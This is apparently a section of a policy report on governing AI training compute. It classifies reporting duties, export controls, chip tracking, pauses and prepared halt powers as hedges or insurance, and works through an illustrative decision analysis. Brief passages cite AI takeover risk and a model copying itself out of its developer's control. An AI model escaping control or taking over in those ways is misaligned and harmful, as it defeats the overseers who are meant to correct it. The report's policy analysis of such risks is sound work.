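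## Compute measures sorted into hedges and insurance

A government that can't wait for experts to agree on how fast AI will advance has several compute policies to choose from, and some do far more harm than others if the forecast is wrong. Requiring a company to report a large training run imposes about the same burden whether AI advances quickly or slowly. Forbidding the run sacrifices little if the model would have been dangerous, but a great deal if it would have sped up medical research.

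*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) divides compute measures into hardware changes, systems for tracking chips and their users, and legal rules such as export limits. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* sorts them by what they limit, who enforces them and who checks. Neither grouping shows what drawbacks a measure has in each possible future. The sorting into hedges and insurance below is this report's own and uses the definitions given earlier.

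A hedge costs most in the futures that turn out well, whereas insurance costs about the same in every future. Some measures are neither hedges nor insurance. A *purchase of information* helps officials find out which future is coming but does not prevent harm by itself. Other measures *lower the probability of harm*, which Ehrlich and Becker called self-protection.

### Reporting duties above a compute threshold

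The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model for dangerous abilities, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, and under the act's timetable the Commission could issue fines from a year later.

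California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, has a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP and places most of its duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, and normally have 15 days to report a serious safety incident. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, covers similar developers and gives them 72 hours. Congress may add a national minimum. *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) describes a draft FRONTIER Act that would generally let states enforce laws at least as protective as that minimum.

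These duties mainly give officials information. Companies spend staff time and lose some secrecy, and this burden is about the same whether growth is slow or fast. If growth is slow, officials learn little that is urgent. If it is fast, a report may be their first sign that a trigger is close, although it helps only if someone is ready to act on it. Legislatures take much longer to pass these laws than companies take to comply. The AI Act's duties on large models began more than four years after the Commission first proposed the law. Such laws are easy to repeal, but companies can't take back what they have already disclosed.

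Better algorithms gradually make a fixed threshold less useful. On the earlier estimates, a model that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today (California's threshold) would need only 10²⁵ (the EU's) in seven months to two years. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that an expert panel regularly revise the threshold, lowering it when a new model matches the previous best on a broad set of tests with less compute. The European Commission can already change the EU's threshold without a full vote of Parliament, but California's legislature would have to amend its law.

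Lowering the threshold also has a drawback, since it would cover more and more small companies and universities. A legislature could instead keep the threshold where it is and accept that it covers only the largest training runs. That is reasonable if new dangers appear first in the most advanced models, but it gives no protection against an old danger that has become cheap to reproduce.

Training totals also leave out the compute used to run a model. Reasoning models do better on hard problems when they have longer to work, so a company can get more ability out of a model without adding to the figure it reports. The European act partly deals with this by letting the Commission designate a model below the threshold on other grounds, such as its abilities or its number of users. But officials then have to judge the model, which loses the simplicity that made a compute threshold attractive.

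### Export controls as the hard case

In October 2022 the United States barred sales of the most advanced AI chips to China and restricted sales of the machines that make them. Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips* recounts that the United States tightened the rules a year later to cover products that Nvidia, the leading American chip designer, had engineered to fall just below the limits. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* loosened the policy by allowing case-by-case sales of the H200, an Nvidia chip one generation behind the Blackwell series. Officials approved nearly 900,000 advanced chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, but these may not all have been delivered, and Nvidia has since stopped selling the H200 to China.

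Chinese companies could also rent chips in other countries. Since 19 November 2026, a rule has required data centres anywhere in the world to get a licence before supplying large amounts of compute to a company headquartered in China. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the threshold at about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and notes an exemption for systems that shops and social networks use to recommend products and posts. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

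Congress may go further. *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* (Eastland, 2026) reports that congressional leaders agreed in early December to attach three chip bills to the annual defence act, which had not yet passed. One, the AI Overwatch Act, would block sales of Blackwell-level chips to China for at least 18 months. Another, the Match Act, would press allies to restrict sales of chipmaking machines.

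Whether these export controls help depends on when powerful AI arrives. If it comes soon, China has less compute at the critical time, and the United States has a longer lead that it could use to slow down and make its own systems safer. If it comes late, Chinese chipmakers will have had years of guaranteed customers at home, and the United States may have lost both the sales and its leverage. If both effects are real, export controls are a hedge, because they help in one future and hurt in the other.

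There is good evidence that the controls currently limit China's compute. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records to estimate that 72 per cent of the AI compute shipped since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips China makes itself. Epoch AI also estimates that Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, will produce less than 4 per cent as much compute as Nvidia in 2026. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* reached a similar figure, even with generous assumptions about Huawei's factories. Huawei is mainly short of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked chips that feed data to the processor. If it can use only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028.

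Chinese companies' efforts to get round the controls also suggest that Huawei's chips are not an adequate substitute. Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI* cites estimates from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that rented foreign chips supply 24 per cent of China's AI compute and smuggled ones 22 per cent. These figures also show how much the controls have leaked. Nobody knows the true volume of smuggling, but Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts it between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents through 2025.

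America's large lead over China in chips has produced a much smaller lead in models, which researchers in both countries put at roughly six months. Better algorithms explain part of the difference. A country with one-seventh of the compute can match a given ability after 21 months if the compute needed for that ability falls threefold a year, 13 months if it falls sixfold, and just under six months if it falls sixtyfold. The calculation is crude, because national totals do not show how much compute any one company puts into a training run. The AI Futures Project attributes much of Chinese developers' progress to *distillation*, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one, and to algorithms discovered in America. It estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped completely.

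The evidence that controls speed up China's own industry is more mixed. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026) reports that Huawei expected its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to about $12 billion in 2026, with orders from Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. Scarcity has also encouraged Chinese engineers to use their chips more efficiently. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes how DeepSeek trained its V3 and R1 models on the H800, a chip Nvidia adapted for China to comply with the early rules.

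Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) finds that the controls correlate with faster Chinese chip production. But China was already subsidising its chip industry before 2022, and demand for AI chips has risen everywhere since. A better test would be how China responds when the controls are relaxed. After Washington announced in December 2025 that it would allow H200 sales, Chinese regulators considered limiting imports and making buyers show that they were also investing in domestic chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*. This suggests that Beijing wants an independent chip industry whether or not America sells to it, so removing the controls would not end that effort, though they may add to it.

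Critics also point to the Cold War, when Western export controls delayed the Soviet bloc's access to technology without preventing it (American Action Forum, *Beyond Chips*). *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) similarly expects any performance gap from the current controls to be short-lived, and mentions Chinese plans to ship a newer type of high-bandwidth memory by 2026. Those plans have gone slowly so far. Epoch AI found that at the start of 2026, China's largest memory maker was producing very little high-bandwidth memory of any kind, and that its technology was two generations behind.

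Huawei can therefore grow quickly and still fall further behind Nvidia, which is also growing. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030. After that, Chinese-made lithography machines and a method of stacking circuits vertically could narrow the gap. If very capable AI arrives in 2030, Kokotajlo's central date, the controls would probably still be working. If it arrives in 2038, Ord's date, almost all the evidence on whether they would still work is historical analogy. For this decade, the case for the hedge is stronger than the case against it, but nobody has measured the loss it may cause in the next.

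Compute controls may also miss some of what makes AI useful to a rival. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) argues that Chinese factories can run efficient open models on modest hardware and collect industrial data that nobody else has. Limits on training compute would do little to reduce this advantage. Because the advantage would grow with time, it adds to the possible loss if powerful AI comes late.

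Nvidia and its suppliers also lose sales that could have paid for research, though *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a study of thirty firms that found no harm to the firms' innovation. Washington can change the rules quickly. It cancelled one worldwide chip rule in May 2025, days before the rule was due to take effect, and put the November 2026 rule into force within a week of issuing it. But changing the rules has no immediate effect on chips that Chinese companies already own, and lifting the controls won't close the factories that China has built. Allowing sales of older chips while withholding new ones, as Washington tried with the H200, is a partial hedge, like the farmer's sale of half her crop.

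### Tracking chips and building limits into them

Export rules work better if officials can tell when a chip has gone missing. In *location verification*, a server at a known site sends a message to a chip and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds or less means the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. A smuggler can delay the reply but can't make it arrive sooner, so the method can show that a chip is near where it should be, as long as nobody has copied the secret key it uses to identify itself. A late reply doesn't show that the chip has moved, because the network may just be slow.

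*Tracking AI Chips*, a report by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, concludes that the cost would be manageable but not trivial. It recommends using physical inspections to follow up leads from the messages, and warns that the method's shortcomings have received too little attention. Inspections have shortcomings too. In December 2025 a US export officer visited a warehouse in South-East Asia to check on a company's servers. According to a later indictment, the company had sent the real servers to China and showed the officer dummy machines with the real servers' stickers on them.

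The third bill in the defence package, the Chip Security Act, would require exported AI chips to have a way to detect diversion. The text that a House committee passed in March 2026 gave the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to impose this requirement. Rehman (2026), who disclaims any legal expertise, objects in the post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that a year is too long and that "periodic" inspections could give owners time to remove incriminating items before inspectors arrive. Without waiting for the law, Nvidia announced in the same week as the congressional agreement that smaller cloud companies outside the United States must use its tracking software.

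Location verification gives regulators information about where chips are and also makes a hedge work better. It costs about the same whether AI grows quickly or slowly. A government can end it later, though foreign customers may already have moved to suppliers that don't track them. It is most valuable if AI grows quickly and the tracking is already in place, because regulators who start late will have to find chips that are already missing.

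Engineers could build stronger limits into chips. Al Ramiah and colleagues discuss a cap on the number of operations a chip will perform in large training runs, a fixed limit on which chips can work together, and a licence the chip needs to keep running. A fixed limit that applies from the first day is a hedge, because it holds back harmless projects as well as dangerous ones. A licence that officials renew routinely, and withhold only in an emergency, is insurance. The licence also creates a target for hackers, who could try to shut down hospitals and banks that use the same chips.

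Al Ramiah and colleagues admit that some of the hardware mechanisms are not ready to use. Even once they are, chips already in data centres would not have them. Suppose the world's stock of AI compute doubles every year, nobody scraps old chips, and every new chip has the mechanism. Half of all compute would then have it after one year, and seven-eighths after three. The eighth without it would equal the world's entire stock at the start. A government that hopes to use such a mechanism in 2030 has to require it well before then.

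### Slowing frontier training now

More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter in 2026 asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing the most advanced AI work. About a week later, the AI Futures Project responded with four tentative proposals for how the United States could start domestically.

The simplest proposal is a temporary pause. Companies would have to use all their compute for *inference*, meaning running existing models for outside customers, and leave any spare chips idle. The second proposal allows some research. At least 70 per cent of compute would go to outside customers and at least 25 per cent to safety research, so a company with 100,000 chips could use no more than 5,000 to make its models more capable. The company would have to publish the results of the safety research and most of the code. The regulator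 would then not need to decide what counts as safety research, because a company has little reason to use those chips for secret capability work if its competitors can read the results. But the publication rule also gives the company a reason to keep its best methods out of the safety experiments, which could make the experiments less useful. The AI Futures Project would therefore start with a smaller share for safety research, such as 5 per cent.

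Both proposals are hedges. Companies keep their income from customers, but everyone gives up the better models that the missing research would have produced. This gives people more time to understand dangerous systems if growth is fast, but delays medicines and other useful work if growth is slow. The AI Futures Project also acknowledges that a constant allocation provides most of its extra time at low levels of capability, where that time is least valuable.

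Its third proposal would bar companies from using a model for AI research until at least nine months after it finished training. How much this slows them depends on how fast AI improves. If the length of tasks that AI can complete doubles every four months, a nine-month-old model handles tasks about a fifth as long as the newest one does. The fraction rises to two-fifths if the doubling time is seven months, and to over three-quarters if it is two years. The rule is still a hedge, but it slows companies only a little when AI improves slowly, which is when people need the rule least. Sceptics who doubt that AI will speed up its own development therefore have less reason to oppose it.

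The fourth measure is a ceiling on risk. Independent assessors would estimate each company's chance of causing an irreversible catastrophe, and the government would require it to stay below a limit such as 1 per cent a month. In the AI Futures Project's example, a full-speed transition to systems better than top human experts carries a 75 per cent chance of an AI takeover, which the ceiling might reduce to about 40 per cent. Three companies that each run a 1 per cent risk every month reach a combined risk of 40 per cent after about 17 months. This measure aims to lower the probability of harm, and it rewards a company for choosing a safer design even if that design is less efficient. But it requires agreement on the kind of probability that people under deep uncertainty dispute. Assessors would have no record of past failures like the one aviation regulators have, so nobody could show that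 an estimate of 1 per cent should have been 5 per cent.

All four are still proposals, and some might need an act of Congress. The AI Futures Project believes the government could order a pause today with little preparation, though preparation would make it cheaper and more effective. A government can also lift a pause quickly, but it cannot recover the lost time. Companies might use the pause to make their existing models cheaper to run or to prepare large amounts of training data, and then advance faster once it ended. If China did not slow down too, the United States could pause for only about a year before losing its lead.

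The project's members are confident that companies should slow down sharply once AI can replace all their human software engineers, which their central estimates place between 2027 and 2030. They disagree about whether to slow down sharply today, but they agree on running small trials now, partly because officials who wait for consensus that AI has passed this milestone may find that it has already reached a more dangerous one.

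### How design changes the class

A cap that starts only when AI reaches a milestone has different downsides from one that starts now, even if the threshold is the same. For example, a law that bans all training runs above 10²⁷ FLOP from January is a hedge. A law that requires developers to report those runs is a way to gather information, and it becomes insurance if it also gives a trained and tested team the power to stop a run when the model fails a specified safety test.

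Suppose the larger models would be worth $50 billion if harmless, all of which the ban would give up. The standby power costs $200 million whatever happens, but if the models are dangerous, officials have a 40 per cent chance of noticing or acting too late. If the chance of danger is 10 per cent, the ban costs an average of $45 billion, and the standby power costs an average of $200 million plus 4 per cent of the harm. The ban is then better only if the harm would exceed about $1.1 trillion. Halving the chance of noticing or acting too late doubles that figure, so practice and staff can matter as much as the threshold.

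How a measure is administered can also change whether it works as a hedge or as insurance. If the team stops every reported run until it has finished a long review, the power is a hedge in practice. If Congress cuts the team's budget, the power remains in law but no longer provides insurance. Even a well-run power has some of a hedge's cost, because investors may avoid projects that officials could stop.

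### A prepared power to halt large runs

To halt a training run, officials have to know that it is happening, decide that it has reached a trigger, issue a lawful order and check that the company has obeyed. In the EU, the Commission can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a dangerous model, but this power applies to models on the market, and a model may do harm while it is still in training. In the United States, giving an agency authority to compel audits might require new legislation. The AI Futures Project recommends choosing outside auditors in advance, agreeing on what they may see, and giving them access similar to an employee's. It thinks heavy penalties and whistleblower protections might be enough to enforce a simple rule before the auditors are ready.

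This preparation is insurance, and its premium is mostly salaries and the companies' loss of privacy. The money may be wasted if growth is slow. The power is valuable under fast growth only if the preparation is finished before the trigger.

Developers could try to avoid monitoring by splitting a run among several data centres, each too small to attract attention. This would make training less efficient, because chips in a big run already spend some of their time waiting for data from one another, and longer distances add to the wait. Officials can also write rules to prevent splitting, as the November export rule does by counting linked data centres together when it applies the threshold of 750 chips. But an inspector still has to find out that the sites are linked, and better methods of training over slow connections would make large buildings a less reliable sign of large runs.

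A government could misuse the power, for instance by halting a company whose owner supports the opposition. Companies could also win over the officials or assessors who are supposed to restrain them. The AI Futures Project considers compute allocations safer than risk assessments in this respect, because the same percentages apply to every company and a breach is easier to prove. That is a good reason to prefer simple rules, although they can affect companies differently. Under a 70 per cent inference rule, a company with few customers would have to leave most of its chips idle, while an established rival could keep serving millions of people. Published triggers, quick appeals to a court and an expiry date for each order would limit abuse further, but would make government action somewhat slower.

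A halt that includes other countries could last much longer. The AI Futures Project estimates that pacing at home gains at most a year or so, whereas an international agreement could gain years and possibly decades. An agreement would also take longer to arrange, because each side would want proof that the other had stopped. That might require devices on data-centre networks that record traffic, or changes to the hardware so that it can run models but not train them. Without such preparation, governments in a crisis might have to switch off most of their AI chips. They would also have to worry about undeclared data centres and the stock of unused chips, which could allow a very fast race if the agreement collapsed.

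Al Ramiah and colleagues call their version of this a "Compute Pause Button" and model it partly on nuclear inspections. They do not assume that the political will or the technology already exists. Building the inspection system is insurance if countries agree to use it only after a trigger. A treaty that stopped training on the day it came into force would be a hedge, and it would impose the same losses as a national pause on many more people.

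The table lists each measure as of early December 2026, with the class that fits its main effect.

| Measure | Class | Status | If growth is slow | If growth is fast | Lead time | Can a government undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting duties | Information | In force in the EU and California; New York from January 2027 | Small cost, little benefit | Early warning, if someone can act on it | Years to legislate, then days or weeks per report | Yes, except for what companies have disclosed |
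| Chip export controls | Hedge | In force; Congress close to tightening them | Lost sales and possibly a stronger Chinese chip industry | A longer American lead | Days to months for the rule, longer for the effect | The rule yes, China's new factories no |
| Location verification | Information | Nvidia requires it of some customers; bill pending | Moderate cost | Better enforcement of export controls | Up to a year after the bill passes | Yes |
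| Limits built into chips | Hedge if always on, insurance if on standby | Partly undeveloped | Lost use of chips, or the cost of the standby system | Hard to evade on new chips, absent from old ones | Several years | Only if the design allows it |
| Pause or compute allocation | Hedge | Proposal | Useful research comes later | Up to about a year of extra time | Short for a pause, longer for an allocation | Yes, but the lost time is gone |
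| Nine-month age rule for models used in AI research | Hedge | Proposal | Small loss | Large slowdown | Time to train auditors | Yes |
| Monthly ceiling on risk | Lower probability of harm | Proposal | Depends on the assessors | Safer designs, if the estimates are sound | Long, because competent assessors are scarce | Yes |
| Power to halt runs at home | Insurance | Partial in the EU, proposal in the US | Premium wasted | Stops a dangerous run, if officials act in time | Years to prepare, then ideally days | Each order yes, the agency less easily |
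| Power to halt runs by treaty | Insurance | Proposal | Larger premium wasted | Could buy years or decades | Longest of all | Yes, with a risk of a sudden race |

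## Choosing among compute measures: a worked case and the attempts so far

Sorting compute measures into hedges and insurance shows the futures in which each costs the most. To choose between them, a government must also judge how large those costs are, how likely fast growth is, and whether a prepared response would work when needed. A small example with invented numbers can show which of these judgements matters most.

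### Three options in three futures

Suppose a government can do nothing, hedge by imposing a binding cap on training compute now, or insure by preparing a power to halt training runs and using it only if AI turns out to be growing dangerously fast. The table shows each option's value to society in three futures, where "trend" means growth continues at its recent rate. The payoffs are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones.

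| Option | Slow growth | Trend growth | Fast growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| No measure | 100 | 80 | −100 |
| Binding cap now | 60 | 55 | 20 |
| Prepared power to halt | 95 | 75 | 60 if it works, −105 if it fails |

With no measure, society does well unless growth is fast, in which case the harm far outweighs the benefits. The cap gives up 40 points under slow growth and 25 under trend growth, but prevents a disaster under fast growth. The prepared power carries a premium of 5 points in every future. If it works under fast growth, officials stop the dangerous runs and society keeps much of what AI offers. If it fails, society suffers the full harm and loses the premium as well.

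If q is the chance that the power works, its average value under fast growth is

60q − 105(1 − q) = 165q − 105.

That comes to −22.5 if the power works half the time and 27 if it works 80 per cent of the time. The cap is worth 20 in the same future.

### What maximin and minimax regret select

Under maximin, the best option is the one whose worst result is highest. The cap's worst result is 20 and the prepared power's is 165q − 105, so the prepared power is better only if q is above about 0.76. Taking no measure is never the best option, because its worst result is −100.

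Minimax regret compares each option with the best one for each future. If q is below 0.76, the cap is best under fast growth. The regrets under slow, trend and fast growth are then 0, 0 and 120 for no measure; 40, 25 and 0 for the cap; and 5, 5 and 125 − 165q for the prepared power. The cap's largest regret is 40, and the prepared power's is smaller if q is above 0.52.

The two rules therefore disagree whenever q is between 0.52 and 0.76. If q is 0.6, the power is worth −6 under fast growth, 26 points less than the cap. Maximin rejects it for that reason, but minimax regret accepts it because a possible loss of 26 is smaller than the 40 points the cap would waste under slow growth. Two officials who agreed on every number in the table could still choose differently if one cared only about avoiding the worst result and the other also counted delayed medicines as a loss.

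Both calculations assume agreement on q, although these rules are appealing because they need no agreed probabilities. Officials who could not agree might treat "the halt works" and "the halt fails" as two separate futures under fast growth. The power's worst result would then be −105 and its largest regret 125, so both rules would select the cap. If the officials could agree on a range for q, the power's result under both rules would depend on the lowest value in that range. With a range from 0.55 to 0.9, minimax regret selects the power and maximin selects the cap. Supporters of a prepared power would therefore gain more by raising the lowest credible estimate of its reliability than by raising the highest.

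### How much the growth forecast matters

Now let p be the probability of fast growth, and split the rest evenly between slow and trend growth. The expected values are:

- no measure: 90 − 190p
- binding cap: 57.5 − 37.5p
- prepared power: 85 − (190 − 165q)p

The table shows which option has the highest expected value.

| Chance that the power works (q) | No measure is best if p is | Prepared power is best if p is | Cap is best if p is |
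|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | below 21% | never | above 21% |
| 0.3 | below 10% | 10–27% | above 27% |
| 0.5 | below 6% | 6–39% | above 39% |
| 0.7 | below 4% | 4–74% | above 74% |
| 0.8 | below 4% | above 4% | never |

If the power works half the time, the government needs to know whether the chance of fast growth is above or below 39 per cent. If it works 80 per cent of the time, the government needs to know only that the chance is above 4 per cent. The cap is not the best choice at any higher forecast, because a power this reliable is better than the cap even when fast growth is certain.

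Suppose "fast growth" means that transformative AI arrives within about five years, which has a chance of about 20 per cent on Ord's forecast and 50 per cent on Kokotajlo's. If q, the reliability, is 0.5, the prepared power is best on Ord's forecast and the cap is best on Kokotajlo's. If q is 0.6, the power is best up to a 51 per cent chance of fast growth, so it is best on both forecasts. In this example, people who disagree about when AI will arrive could agree on the policy if reliability rose by ten percentage points.

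Reliability can therefore matter more than the growth forecast, but only if a fairly reliable response is possible. When q is below about 0.14, the power is never the best option, and the choice between the cap and no measure depends entirely on the forecast.

By the same formulas, raising the power's reliability, q, from 0.5 to 0.8 adds 49.5p to its expected value. On Ord's forecast the gain is 9.9 points, so the government could spend almost twice the original premium on the improvement and be no worse off. On Kokotajlo's forecast the gain is nearly 25 points.

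### Changing the premium and the cost of the cap

The results might depend on the numbers chosen. For example, the premium of 5 may be too low if investors avoid projects that officials could stop. The next table shows the results with one change at a time.

| Change | Minimax regret selects the power if q is above | Maximin selects the power if q is above | At q = 0.5, the power has the best expected value if p is |
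|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 0.52 | 0.76 | 6–39% |
| Premium of 10 | 0.55 | 0.79 | 12–32% |
| Premium of 20 | 0.61 | 0.85 | never |
| Cap gives up half as much under slow and trend growth | 0.64 | 0.76 | 6–21% |
| Cap gives up half as much again | 0.39 | 0.76 | 6–51% |
| Cap holds only 80% of the time | 0.35 | 0.59 | 6–65% |

A higher premium weakens the case for the power most when the power is unreliable. At a premium of 20, a power that works half the time is never worth having, but one that works 80 per cent of the time is still the best option if the chance of fast growth is between 15 and 61 per cent. In every other row, a power that works 80 per cent of the time is the best option whenever the chance of fast growth is above 8 per cent. The lesson about reliability therefore still holds under these changes, unless the premium is very high.

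Changing how much the cap gives up under slow and trend growth doesn't affect maximin, which depends only on the fast future, but it greatly affects minimax regret. If the cap gave up half as much, the power would have to work 64 per cent of the time, instead of 52, to be the better choice under minimax regret.

The last row corrects a bias in the original example, which assumed that the power might fail but the cap never would. Companies can evade a cap, and better algorithms can let them build dangerous models below it. Suppose the cap holds 80 per cent of the time and is worth −120 when it fails, because society suffers the harm and has also given up some of the benefits. Its average value under fast growth then falls from 20 to −8, so the prepared power can be much less reliable and still be the better choice. A fair comparison needs an estimate of each measure's reliability.

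The example also assumes that the power already exists. If it takes three years to build, q is close to zero until then. With the original payoffs, the government should impose a cap for those years only if it thinks the chance of fast growth in that period is above 21 per cent. The law could end the cap once the halt team had passed its tests. Supporters of the cap would then have a reason to set tests that no team could pass, so someone else would have to design the tests.

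### What the reliability of a halt depends on

A halt can fail at any of four steps: detection, decision, order or verification. If each step succeeds 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all four succeed 66 per cent of the time. That is high enough for minimax regret but too low for maximin. At 95 per cent a step, the overall success rate is 81 per cent, which is high enough for both rules. At 80 per cent, it is 41 per cent, which is too low for either.

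One weak step can make the whole power unreliable. If three steps each succeed 95 per cent of the time but the courts approve an order quickly enough only half the time, the power works 43 per cent of the time. Perfecting one of the three stronger steps would raise that to 45 per cent, while raising the courts' rate to 90 per cent would bring it to 77 per cent. A government therefore needs to test the whole chain to find out where to spend its money. Exercises will probably overstate q, because a real period of fast growth would leave less time for each step than a rehearsal does.

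Using force to halt AI development in another country would be even less reliable. Some strategists have proposed a doctrine called MAIM, under which the United States and China would each threaten to attack the other's AI projects if they came too close to superintelligence. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, argues that this threat is not credible because neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, intelligence about the rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify a war, and there is no obvious threshold at which to attack. These problems weaken three of the four steps, so anyone who counts on the doctrine as insurance should assume a low q.

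### Attempts to apply the full method to AI

The example uses three futures and invented payoffs, whereas a full Robust Decision Making study uses thousands of model runs. Several people have proposed using the method for AI policy.

*Decision-Making under Deep Uncertainty*, a two-part series that Reddel wrote in 2023 for AI governance researchers, describes such a study in the most detail. The uncertainties would include how suddenly AI gains new abilities, how many secret laboratories exist and how much compute very capable AI requires. The policy levers would include monitoring the chip supply chain, licensing developers and requiring chips to save occasional snapshots of the model they are training for inspectors to check later. Analysts would judge the results on many measures, including harm from AI, the pace of progress, public trust and compliance costs.

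To connect these lists, Reddel suggests an *agent-based model*, a simulation in which actors such as developers, regulators, the public and AI systems each follow their own rules. Reddel prefers this to adapting a standard economic model of climate change, which assumes that markets are in balance and that people foresee the future perfectly. Neither assumption suits a sudden jump in AI ability, when people might panic. But an agent-based model needs a rule for how each actor behaves, and nobody has watched a government or a company respond to such a jump. Analysts could vary the rules as well as the numbers, but they would still have to think of the right rules to include. Reddel calls the examples very rough, and the series contains no working model. When a reader asked what the method would recommend, the reply was that nobody could know without building and running a model.

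A 2026 project proposal with a more practical aim calls for software that would generate tens of thousands of futures for AI policy organisations. Ideally, a consultancy of three founders would adapt it to each client. The software is meant to help them prepare for events in detail, down to which official to approach in the first two days of a crisis. If China blockaded Taiwan, for example, the right advice might depend on whether the chip factories survived, whether the United States had stockpiled chips and which party was in office. Planners who write a handful of scenarios by hand will miss most such combinations.

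The proposal also lists reasons for doubt. Policy organisations may have no staff to spare for a new method. If several used the same model, they might all make the same mistake. Signposts may be of little use where companies and governments keep their progress secret, because the first visible sign could come when it is already time to act. Like Reddel's series, the proposal only outlines a model.

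*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) uses the reasoning behind Robust Decision Making but does not propose a simulation. AI companies' safety policies specify what triggers action by the company itself, but include few plans for what companies, cloud providers and governments would do together if prevention failed. Some failures would also fit none of the existing categories. For instance, a model might copy itself out of a company's control but be unable to improve itself further, and it is unclear whose plan would apply.

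Mengesha's remedy is a Scenario Response Registry. A public authority would keep a library of scenarios, and each organisation would file a plan stating what would trigger it to act, what it would do and what resources it had set aside. The authority would then check the plans for gaps and conflicts. Organisations that filed good plans might get easier access to public computing resources, and those that failed to act on their own triggers might forfeit a bond. A first version would need only a set of scenarios, some willing participants, a reviewer and regular exercises.

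Filed plans and joint exercises would address the weakest part of the worked example, which is that nobody knows q. They would show whether the people who have to carry out a halt have compatible ideas of how to do it. Mengesha acknowledges that organisations might file plans they could not or would not carry out, that officials might mistake a full registry for real preparation, and that regulated companies might keep the scenarios too narrow. Regular exercises would expose some empty plans, but a company that behaves well in an exercise may still resist an order that would cost it billions.

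None of these authors ran a model. As of December 2026, no full Robust Decision Making study of compute policy appears to exist. The nearest precedent that Mengesha cites is a 2025 study of state support for nuclear programmes in Britain.

A first study of compute policy could start with quantities that people already estimate, rather than simulate the whole of society. These include the doubling time of AI capability, the yearly fall in the compute needed for a given ability, the lead time of a response and the chance that it works. Analysts could vary each across its published range and find the combinations in which a cap or a prepared power does badly. This might show, for instance, whether a halt with a 12-month lead time fails mainly because growth is fast or because officials are slow. Analysts would still have to put a value on a catastrophe and on delayed research, so different groups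 would need to run the model with their own values.

### Testing a policy with a single story

Policy groups have so far relied on written scenarios instead. The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* offers five for testing policies, ranging from a new slump in AI to an intelligence explosion. The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* recommends asking anyone who proposes a policy to write a plausible, detailed story in which the policy makes the world better. The writer has to keep asking what happens next and whether each company and government is acting in its own interest.

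The project uses legal liability for AI companies as an example. Suppose an American company is using an AI system to do its research 50 times faster but isn't sure that the system shares its goals, and a Chinese rival is two months behind. The company may lose control of the system if it continues, but it will lose its lead if it stops. The threat of a lawsuit does little to resolve this dilemma, although liability might have prevented some careless releases earlier. The method also changed the project's plans. Its members wanted a story in which the United States and China agreed to pause, then realised that the technology to verify such an agreement did not exist. They added a crash programme to develop it earlier in the story, and began to treat that work as more urgent.

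Writing a detailed story helps analysts find steps that a model may leave out, even if they run it thousands of times. But a story covers only one future, and people tend to find an event more likely once they have imagined it in detail. The AI Futures Project accepts this and recommends writing several stories. Analysts could combine the two methods by using a simple model to find the conditions in which a policy fails, then writing a story about those conditions to see whether the failure makes sense.

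### Eight worlds for American strategy

Other authors have compared futures by hand to find a strategy that holds up in most of them. Jake Sullivan, the US National Security Adviser from 2021 to 2025, and Tal Feldman, who built AI systems for the government, do this in *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (*Foreign Affairs*, 2026). They ask three questions with two possible answers each, which makes eight possible worlds. The questions are whether AI progress will lead to superintelligence or level off for a long time, whether other countries will find it easy or hard to copy breakthroughs, and whether China is racing to build the most advanced systems or concentrating on using existing ones.

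Their view of export controls depends on the world. If superintelligence is possible, copying is hard and China is racing, they would tighten the controls as far as enforcement allows. If copying is easy because China has developed its own chips and software, the controls are useless. If copying is easy because Chinese companies learn from the outputs of American models, the controls can still gain some time. If AI levels off while copying is easy and China is racing, strict controls might harm the United States by slowing the spread of American systems abroad.

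Sullivan and Feldman advise officials to choose the world they think most likely as a base case, then hedge against the worst of the others. Officials should identify which policies work in several worlds, which they could reverse, and which would do damage if the base case were wrong. They should also prepare a plan for each world, and intelligence agencies should watch for signs of a shift from one world to another.

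The eight worlds have no dates, so superintelligence in 2028 and superintelligence in 2045 belong to the same world, even though a power to halt training might be ready by 2045 but not by 2028. The scheme also defines success as keeping America's advantage, which would make it less useful to other countries. It does not separate safe from dangerous superintelligence, though it suggests doing so later if superintelligence comes within reach. Starting from a base case also brings back the dispute over whose forecast to use.

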